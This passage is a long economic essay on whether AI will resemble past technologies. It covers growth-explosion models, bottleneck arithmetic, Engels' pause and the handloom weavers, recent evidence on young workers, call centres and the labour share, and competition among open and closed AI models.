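The growth rate is constant if *B* is zero, and doubles each time the economy doubles in size if *B* is 1. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 essay by Garfinkel, one commenter estimated *B* at about 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by 46%, and output would reach infinity in a finite time.

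Guesses about Bronze Age output are weak evidence for that conclusion. Garfinkel found that the result depended on the estimation method and the data used, and saw less reason to expect explosive growth than people had supposed. The formula also fits recent American history badly. If the world's formula applied to a single country, the roughly twentyfold rise in average US income since the 1870s should have made growth about five times as fast.

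Garfinkel found it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was instead a "phase transition", a change from one fairly steady growth rate to another. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed such a history in 2000. As AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains, this view implies slower growth than continuous acceleration would, until another transition perhaps makes growth much faster. This view is consistent with both Karpathy's steady 2% and Patel's jump. There have been only two such transitions, to farming and to industry, which is far too few to tell whether AI will cause a third.

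Patel also mentioned Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which he said had grown by more than 10% a year for decades. Their growth shows that a place can build factories, housing and ports at that speed. But they were catching up, and could copy technology and buy machines that already existed elsewhere, while the richest economies have no one ahead of them to copy.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Economists who doubt that growth will explode usually point to the work that AI can't do. Suppose AI does for free the tasks that make up 20% of the economy's costs, and nothing can replace the other 80%. Each unit of output now costs 0.8 of what it did, so if the freed workers and machines all move to the remaining tasks, the economy can produce 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain adds about 2.3% a year.

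The example is close to Karpathy's own view of the economy. He told Patel he guessed that only 10% to 20% of it was pure knowledge work, which someone could do from home. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought this was too low and cited a McKinsey figure of 31% of American workers in 2010. If those workers also accounted for 31% of costs, making their work free would add 3.8% a year for ten years. This is much more than Karpathy expects but much less than Patel's 20%.

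| Share of costs that becomes free | Maximum output, compared with before | Extra growth if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% a year |
| 31% | 1.45 times | 3.8% a year |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% a year |
| 84% | 6.25 times | 20% a year |

For AI to produce 20% annual growth for a decade in this way, it would have to do five-sixths of all work at no cost, including a great deal of building, farming, nursing and driving.

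These limits assume that people can't replace expensive things with cheap ones at all. In practice they can to some extent, for example by meeting over video instead of flying. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when people can't switch and rises as switching gets easier. If a share *s* of costs becomes free and σ is below 1, output can rise to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

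times its old level. With σ at 0.5, free tasks worth 20% of costs raise output by up to 56% instead of 25%, and 20% growth for a decade requires about 60% of work to become free instead of 84%. When σ reaches 1, there is no limit at all. Much of the disagreement about growth therefore comes down to a number that nobody can measure for an economy full of capable AI.

Jones and his fellow economist Christopher Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links" and assume that σ is below 1. Balsinde (2026), summarising their Princeton seminar, reports that unlimited productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%, because those tasks are a small part of it. In a draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti calculated that faster automation would make output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher by 2060. The 4% gain amounts to about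 a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth a year.

In their fastest scenario, all kinds of machine improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of their reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than they allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the divide between the two camps largely to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

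The arithmetic is sound, but it treats AI as a single gain that comes to an end, like the light bulb. It leaves out any extra machines that people build with the new output and any tasks that AI learns to do later.

### Slow automation with explosive growth

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, put both of these into a model and got a surprising result. The three MIT economists assume that AI learns a task from data, and that data comes from doing the task. Firms use whichever of AI or people is cheaper for each task. When AI does a task, its productivity is

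$$f \times D^{\eta}$$

Here *D* is the amount of data about the task, and *f* measures how useful that data is. The number η lies between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. If η is 0.5, for example, AI needs four times as much data to become twice as productive.

Firms first automate the tasks that have plenty of data. If the economy could do more of those tasks and less of the others, automation might stop there. But when the tasks depend on each other, firms also have to keep doing the ones with little data. Doing these bottleneck tasks gradually produces the data needed to automate them, so in the long run AI does almost everything.

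With a fixed stock of machines, this takes a very long time. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes many times as long as the last. For example, people might do half of all tasks after 10 years, a quarter after 100 and an eighth after 1,000. They would keep the remaining tasks mainly because their labor was cheaper than the computing power needed to replace it.

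The outcome changes completely when firms can invest in more machines. Suppose output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the amount of capital and *A* is how much each unit of it produces. If people save a share *s* of output and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, then output grows by at least

$$sA - \delta$$

With savings of 25%, wear of 5% and *A* at 0.3, growth is 2.5% a year. If better data doubles *A* to 0.6, growth rises to 10%, and if *A* doubles again to 1.2, growth rises to 25%. In this model more output produces more data, which raises *A* and so increases output again. *A* keeps rising instead of levelling off as it ordinarily would, and growth speeds up until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

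No real economy can do that, so the model must stop being a good description at some point, probably because it includes only capital and labour. It leaves out land, energy and raw materials, any of which could become the next bottleneck. It also assumes that data stays useful forever and that AI's productivity at a task has no ceiling. The model gives no dates, so the explosion could be ten years away or a thousand.

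Even so, the model shows a gap in Karpathy's argument, which treats steady growth as a consequence of slow diffusion. In the model, automation can be slow for a long time and growth can still explode later, so a decade of 2% growth wouldn't show that he was right about the decade after. The economists cite his idea of verifiability as a reason why data might build up faster for some tasks than for others, yet they arrive at something like Patel's forecast.

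The model may also help explain why AI has done much more for software than for most other work. Farboodi and colleagues consider an economy with a "core" of tasks, such as those in coding, where data from each task helps AI with the others, and a "periphery" of tasks where that data is of little use. As AI gets better at the core tasks, firms earn more by using their computers for those tasks, which can delay automation everywhere else. Rapid progress in coding would then be weak evidence that similar progress was near in the rest of the economy.

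### AI doing research

If AI is a new method of invention, a change in growth should begin in research. Karpathy accepts that language models help engineers build the next models, but he told Patel that this was "part of the same speed-up" that search engines and code editors had brought. Zvi objected that AI was already speeding up AI progress substantially, and would do so more as it improved. The evidence since then is mixed. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, but writing code is just one part of research, and OpenAI's agents could complete only about a quarter of one kind of coding task in the company's research without help.

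Bottlenecks limit research too. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, times as fast. That limit rises steeply as AI's share of the work grows, reaching five times the original speed at 80%. Whatever AI can't supply, such as the computing power for experiments, would then hold research back.

Faster AI research wouldn't raise GDP much by itself, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy. But it would lead sooner to AI that can do other work, including physical work, which would ease the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti describe. This is the best reason to think that their figure of 4% by 2040 is too low. Their model includes the automation of research, but they based it on past decades of automation, and AI may take over research tasks faster than earlier machines took over other work.

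In other sciences, the bottleneck may move to testing. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time coming up with hypotheses and half testing them. If AI supplied all the hypotheses, the laboratory could spend all its time testing and would test twice as many. Any hypotheses beyond that would go untested.

A longer list of hypotheses could still be useful if AI also helped to pick the best ones. Mathematicians can largely avoid the problem of slow testing, because a computer can check their proofs. But most research that raises output is on things like medicines, batteries and crops, where somebody has to run a trial, build a prototype or wait for a harvest. AI will speed up that research much less until it can also do the testing.

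## Are workers faring as they did in the Industrial Revolution?

Most American workers have kept their jobs since ChatGPT came out, but young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind their peers, and employees' share of national income has dropped below half. People who expect worse often point to Britain in the early nineteenth century, when output grew for decades while wages barely rose. The economic historian Robert Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's factory workers in an 1845 book.

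### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker in Britain with the real wage, which is money pay adjusted for the cost of living. The output figures come from estimates by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, and the wage figures from Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' earnings. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but the real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%, which closed most of the gap.

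| Growth per year | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–60 | 1860–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.26% | 0.63% | 1.12% | 1.03% |
| Real wage | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.86% | 1.61% |

Wages were completely flat only from 1800 to 1830, but someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average pay began to rise.

The gains went mainly to people who owned businesses and buildings. By Allen's estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, while profits' share rose from 20% to over 40%. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

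Allen's explanation is that Britain ran short of capital. The new technology needed mills and machines, and the people who moved to the towns needed houses and streets. Firms could seldom make do with extra workers instead. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, at only about 0.2. In a simplified version of his model, which leaves out land, this number determines how income divides between owners and workers:

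$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{labour's income}} = c\left(\frac{K}{AL}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Here *K* is the stock of capital, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is how productive technology makes each worker, and *c* is a constant. With σ at 0.2, the exponent is −4. If invention raises *A* so quickly that capital per unit of *AL* falls by 10%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by about 52%. If owners of capital had been getting 25% of income, they would now get about 34%.

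The high profits eventually ended the capital shortage. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents. As more income went to profits, investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

Allen also ran his model with parts of the history removed. Without faster productivity growth, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. Without population growth, the pause almost disappeared, because Britain no longer had to house and equip so many new workers. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, since the population grew just as quickly after 1860, when wages were rising.

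The American workforce is growing slowly today, which on its own would make another pause less likely. But in Allen's model, technology that lets one person do the work of two affects the division of income in the same way as doubling the number of workers. The billions of AI workers that Patel expects would be an extreme case. They would make chips, power stations and data centres scarce and very profitable, at least until investors had built enough of them. That would probably take less time than it took Victorian mill owners to build enough mills, because today's investors can borrow from all over the world instead of waiting for their own profits.

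### The handloom weavers

Some workers did much worse than the average. In the 1770s and 1780s, new machines made cotton yarn cheap, but people still had to weave it into cloth by hand. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that between 1793 and 1817 these weavers earned 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's.

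Handloom weavers' high pay made it worth replacing them. William Horrocks's power loom, which he patented in 1802, sent the shuttle across about 35 times a minute, whereas a good handloom weaver averaged 65. The machine could still compete because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and mill owners paid the women who operated it less than a handloom weaver earned. A separate machine for preparing the thread also allowed one weaver, with an assistant, to run two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers' relative pay had stayed as low as in 1770, a power loom would have needed to reach about 70 passes a minute to be profitable, a speed that inventors took almost 20 more years to achieve.

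Power looms wove about 5% of Britain's cotton cloth in 1815 and 95% in 1845. According to figures Crafts collected, a weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

Handloom weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. In 1820 there were more of them than ever, although their best years were already over, so the number of jobs was a poor guide to their prospects. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think the weavers' plight probably influenced the economist David Ricardo, who saw the effects of power looms while serving on a parliamentary committee and became much more pessimistic about how machines affect the demand for labour.

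Weavers in Ulster kept their handlooms for longer. The power looms that wove cotton needed only small changes to weave Ulster's linen, but Irish labour was so cheap that the machines didn't pay. After the famine of the 1840s there were fewer workers, wages rose, and manufacturers began to install power looms.

### Was there really a pause?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, re-examined the comparison using newer GDP estimates. He found that Allen's 46% should have been 39% even with the older data, but his main objection was about prices.

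Suppose a mill worker earns 100 pence a week, and the price of a yard of cloth falls from 10 pence to 5 while bread costs the same as before. The worker's pay used to be worth 10 yards of cloth and is now worth 20, so the mill owner is giving up twice as much of the mill's output. But if the worker spends the money on bread, it buys no more than it did. To measure living standards, we should adjust pay for the cost of living. To find labour's share of income, we should adjust it for the prices of everything the economy produces, because

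$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{pay per worker} \div \text{price of output}}{\text{output per worker}}$$

Allen had no yearly index of output prices for the period, so he used the cost of living for both. The choice matters because Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. The table gives Crafts's figures, with Allen's estimate of the labour share in the last row.

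| | 1770 | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (1770 = 100) | 100 | 114 | 116 | 144 | 164 |
| Pay, adjusted for the cost of living | 100 | 109 | 112 | 127 | 155 |
| Pay, adjusted for the price of output | 100 | 104 | 112 | 140 | 167 |
| Labour share, Crafts | 61% | 56% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Labour share, Allen | 57% | 56% | 48% | 49% | 44% |

On these figures, labour's share of income hardly changed between 1770 and 1860. Profits rose from 17% to 31%, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly.

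This weakens Allen's explanation more than his observation. He inferred the low value of σ from the fall in labour's share, so if the share didn't fall, there is much less evidence for a capital shortage. But workers live on what their pay can buy, and by Crafts's own figures it bought less than 5% more in 1830 than in 1800. Some of the gains that workers missed went to foreigners, because the price of British exports fell so far between 1801 and 1840 that the same quantity of them paid for 44% fewer imports.

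Historians also disagree about how much real wages rose. From 1780 to 1840, Allen's index of real wages rises by 18%, one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf by 35%, and one by Gregory Clark by 46.5%. Output per worker rose by 38% or 39%, so on Clark's figures wages did not lag behind output. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic series. Allen thinks some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and he still finds a pause, though a milder one, when he uses that index.

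Crafts also considers population, which grew by about 0.4% a year before 1770 and by 1.1% a year over the next half-century. He estimates that in earlier times, that much extra population would have cut real wages by about 25%, so he regards even a small rise in wages as a good result.

Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, goes further and calls the usual story "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, blames debt from the Napoleonic Wars and a run of bad harvests, and argues that there was too little new output for anyone to capture. His point about output agrees with Crafts. But the war and the harvests could explain why wages stagnated, so they don't show that wages grew. If they were the main causes, the pause in wage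 growth did happen, but we can learn little about technology from it. Allen replies to such explanations that his model reproduces the timing without wars or bad harvests, although a model can fit the data and still leave out something important.

In a 2021 article, Crafts wrote that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that does serious harm to workers' living standards. That seems right about the average worker's share of income, but it doesn't rule out serious harm in particular trades, and Crafts himself says that mechanisation was devastating for some workers. Many other people found better work, as the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. If AI follows this precedent, national averages may look tolerable for years while a few occupations collapse.

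### The mix of jobs since ChatGPT

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University look for disruption by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations changes. They compare the pace since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the pace after computers and the internet arrived, according to CFO Brew's *AI's changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025). In an article for Brookings, they argued that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk. They instead found broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

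The Lab reached a similar result in its edition of 14 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), it found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

This finding fits all three comparisons. Computers took decades to reduce middle-paid work, and steam and electricity were even slower, so we would expect little change after four years. But it is evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced workers on a large scale.

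The measure also can't detect changes within an occupation. Suppose 100,000 people work as programmers, and firms hire 2,000 fewer beginners but keep an additional 2,000 experienced programmers. The occupation stays the same size, so the mix of occupations does not change.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026, to track employment by age in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Like the Yale researchers, they find no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no similar gap.

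The 19% is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. If employment of young people in less exposed work had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed occupations. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do their own tasks.

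Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others blamed the end of a hiring spree at technology firms, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo sees a labour market in which firms are neither hiring nor firing much. Such a market is hard on beginners because they need to find a first job, but it doesn't obviously explain why they do worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

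The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. It has also kept growing, and Leng Mou (2026) reports on the Chinese business site Huxiu that it was about 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A hiring spree that ended in 2022 becomes a less convincing explanation each year that the gap widens.

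Other weaknesses are more serious. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare people with similar education, so some of it may reflect a bad market for graduates in general. Some of the groups had begun to diverge before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gap of 16% after allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring, but Leng Mou says that results adjusted this way now depend more on how the researchers set up the model. Brynjolfsson's team describes its findings as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause.

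*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, looks at the subjects people studied instead of the jobs they hold. Among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of these graduates went into lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in unemployment figures. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. They compared changes in unemployment among recent graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees, so that a general slump would not look like an effect of AI. Recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to either of the other groups. Counting people who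 said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two points to the rate, but the rise over time was still not significant. In Canada, MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a similar conclusion from the national statistics agency.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A computing graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from ADP's count of young programmers and lowers average earnings in the Census figures, but is not unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI's effects may appear as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. The 5-point fall in employment is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's results. Some of those graduates may have gone back to university, and a household survey includes so few recent graduates that it could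 easily miss a small rise in unemployment.

The payroll pattern best fits the comparison with computing. When software took over the easier part of bookkeeping, the number of bookkeepers fell, but experienced people who could do the rest remained valuable. AI seems to be having a similar effect in exposed occupations, where it can search, write first drafts and fill in tables, as a new recruit would. So far it has mostly spared experienced workers and shut out newcomers. Power looms, by contrast, ruined skilled adults by making their skill worthless, and mill owners replaced them with cheaper workers.

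That could change if firms stop training people. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior staff would come from if junior roles disappeared. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that the council once did with a staff of roughly 35. But Casey Mulligan, a former council economist, says that the AI tools he built for two federal offices helped increase the demand for economists.

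### Pay

In the payroll data, firms have adjusted by hiring fewer people and left base pay alone. Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measures exposure using records of what people ask Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

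If this is right, it is the closest match to the Industrial Revolution in the recent evidence, since handloom weavers' pay also fell before their numbers did. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, but top earners showed no significant effect even though they tend to use AI more, which casts doubt on the finding. Low-paid workers had also won unusually large pay rises during the labour shortage after the pandemic. Their wage growth would have slowed anyway when the shortage eased, and part of that slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

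### Call centres, radiologists and mathematicians

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said call-centre work was a good candidate for automation because it consists of many short, similar tasks that workers do entirely on a computer. He expected AI to handle perhaps 80% of the tasks and pass the rest to people, who would also supervise the AI systems.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that it studied, half of the workers who leave call center jobs go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR)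 uses the ADP data to show that employment has fallen among young American customer service workers but held steady or grown among older ones.

Karpathy was right about the direction, but a fall of 5.3% is much smaller than we would see if AI were handling 80% of the same number of calls. The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) that contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, added about 60,000 workers in 2025. That figure comes from the industry's association and includes back-office workers.

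Ulster's linen weavers suggest one reason for the difference. Replacing a worker saves less money where wages are low, so firms are likely to automate call centres in America before those in Manila. Companies may also be moving calls from rich countries to cheaper ones, as they did long before chatbots, in which case AI did not cause all of the decline in rich countries. The call-centre evidence therefore fits both computing and the Industrial Revolution. Under either precedent, growth in the Philippines could end abruptly once AI becomes cheaper than a Filipino worker.

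Karpathy gave radiology as an example of a job that resisted automation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them at reading scans. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 10%.

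Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and take responsibility for the result. Reading images faster can lead doctors to order more of them. This fits the computing comparison, in which jobs survive the automation of a central task, as bank tellers' jobs did after cash machines arrived. It does not guarantee that radiologists' jobs are safe. Handloom weavers were well paid and growing in number shortly before their trade collapsed, and tellers' numbers held up for decades before mobile banking reduced them.

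Mathematics should be a harder test for people, because computers can check proofs and AI has already produced famous ones. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

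Their answers fit Karpathy's idea of verifiability, and neither of the other comparisons singles out mathematicians. But the survey measured expectations, not lost jobs. People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, and university budgets affect academic careers too. Universities also pay most mathematicians partly to teach. An AI that proves theorems doesn't remove the need for lecturers, though it may make it much harder for a young mathematician to stand out by proving something new.

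### The labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total earned from producing everything in the country. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers' share is below half.

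A falling labour share resembles Engels' pause, at least in Allen's version, because it means that output is growing faster than pay. But labour's share has been declining in rich countries for decades. Crafts cites studies that attribute much of the earlier fall to the automation of routine tasks and to machines getting cheaper. Other explanations include weaker trade unions, the movement of factories abroad and the growing power of large companies. Because the decline began well before ChatGPT, it fits the comparison with computing at least as well as the comparison with steam.

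AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anybody. Firms that sell chips and computing power are making large profits from the building boom, and those profits count as income but not as pay. The equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, and gross domestic income includes this depreciation. Suppose an economy earns $100, of which $50 is pay. If faster depreciation raises total income to $102 while jobs and pay stay the same, the labour share falls from 50% to about 49%.

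The figure also leaves out the earnings of self-employed people, so it falls when employees become freelancers. It counts taxes on products and imports as part of total income, so higher tariffs can push it down.

To connect the fall in the labour share to the use of AI, economists would need to show that the share fell most in the industries that use AI most, not just in those that build it. They could also look for new tasks that AI creates for people. In the later nineteenth century, new work such as operating telephones and maintaining machines helped wages to catch up. Kishtainy notes that much recent AI is designed to automate work instead, and that some economists want governments to encourage uses that would need more people, for example in teaching and health care.

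## Will AI be sold and regulated like electricity, software or factory industry?

How much of the income from AI goes to its owners depends partly on whether customers can switch to a competitor. A household can't switch to another set of power lines, which is why governments control what many electricity companies charge. The case for controlling AI prices is much weaker if a business can change models in an afternoon. As of late 2026 it often can, so the market for models looks more like the software market than the electricity market, although a few large companies still control most of the expensive hardware that models need.

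### Karpathy's three comparisons

In his 2025 talk on Software 3.0 (programming a model in ordinary language), Karpathy quoted Ng's line about electricity and found some truth in it. An AI company spends heavily to train a model and then charges by the token, or word fragment, as a power company spends heavily to build a grid and then charges by the kilowatt-hour. Customers expect the service to be fast, consistent and always on. Several models had failed in the days before the talk, leaving people unable to work, and Karpathy called this an "intelligence brownout".

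Karpathy also compared AI companies to chip factories, because both cost a great deal to build and depend on research secrets concentrated in a few firms. A company that trains its models on Nvidia's chips resembles a chip designer that outsources its manufacturing. Google, which trains on its own chips, is more like Intel, which owns its factories. Karpathy thought the comparison was a little muddy, since software is easier to change than a factory and so harder to defend against rivals.

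He preferred to compare a language model to an operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory and runs its other programs. In this comparison, the model acts as the processor and the context window as the memory. A few companies sell closed models, which he compared to Windows and macOS, and he thought the models built around Meta's Llama might grow into an open alternative like Linux. People can run the code editor Cursor on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, just as they can run many programs on either Windows or a Mac.

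In Karpathy's view, this new kind of computer is at about the stage ordinary computers had reached in the 1960s. Computers were then so expensive that many people shared one through terminals, an arrangement called time-sharing. AI users have a similar reason to share machines. To produce each token, a machine has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the machine reads 500 gigabytes a second, someone using it alone gets at most five tokens a second. A data centre can use each read of the weights to serve 100 people at once, producing up to 500 tokens a second with the same memory. Karpathy saw early signs of a personal-computer era in people who ran models on Mac mini desktops, but he said it hadn't really happened yet.

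Andrej Karpathy, who compares today's language models to the computers of the 1960s, points out that their first users were different. Governments and large companies were the first customers for computers, while ordinary people took up language models first, for questions like how to boil an egg. The early buyers of mainframes could negotiate terms and employ experts to inspect what they bought. An ordinary person using a chatbot can do neither, so consumer protection matters earlier for AI than it did for computers.

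Karpathy described AI as an operating system that the labs manufacture and distribute like a utility "for now". The three comparisons can all be true, because they describe how companies make AI, how they sell it and how people build on it, but they imply different kinds of markets.

The electricity analogy implies that AI will be sold by local monopolies. If power lines along a street cost $1,000 a year and serve 100 homes, one company can cover the cost by charging each home $10. Two companies that each ran their own lines and served half the homes would have to charge $20 for the same electricity, so it makes sense to allow only one and have a regulator limit its prices.

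AI may not end up with a single giant supplier, even though a company can spread the large cost of training a model over any number of customers. Models differ in what they do well, and a rival usually overtakes the best one within months, so the leader has to keep paying to stay ahead. Karpathy noted that models also don't compete for physical space. Customers can reach half a dozen suppliers through the internet connection they already have.

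If the chip-factory comparison holds, a few producers will make the best models and everyone else will have to buy from them. Under the operating-system comparison, several platforms would compete. Customers would find it hard to leave a platform once they had built programs on it, and would eventually move to their own machines.

### Can customers leave?

Some of the best evidence on switching comes from an investigation by two US House committees into American firms' use of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash said it could abandon most of them almost immediately, but replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take six months.

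Programs written for Windows are hard to move to another operating system because they rely on functions that only Windows provides. But instructions in English work more or less well on any capable model. Switching models is slow when a firm has built a lot of ordinary software around one, because it has to test all of that software again with the replacement. This lock-in seems weaker than the lock-in to Windows, but it will probably grow as firms give agents access to more of their systems.

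Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that half the developers surveyed used both open and closed models, while 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones. It also describes traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the customer chooses. Google received the most requests for 51 weeks, until the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service designed for switching, so they are hardly typical customers. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, favours open models.

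Buyers may not know whose model they are using. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Electricity customers wouldn't notice which power station supplied them either, but Anysphere adapted the model and sold it under its own name, which is closer to how software firms use open-source components.

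### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models are those anyone can download, run and adapt. They matter to competition because many firms can sell the same model after one developer has paid to train it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models by taking each open model's score on a common index and finding when a public closed model first reached that score.

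| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. A firm satisfied with the best public model of early September could therefore download something about as good three months later. Raschka warns that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The average score also hides some large differences. For example, Mozilla reports that one of Google's closed models scored 89% on a test of finding several facts in a very long text,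 while one of DeepSeek's open models scored 41%.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They described a widespread fear that models would become a commodity and ruin the leading companies' profits. That had not happened when they wrote in August, and customers were still paying Anthropic a great deal for a lead of a few months. Such a lead may be worth paying for when a better model can finish work that an older one can't, but it would be worth much less if progress slowed.

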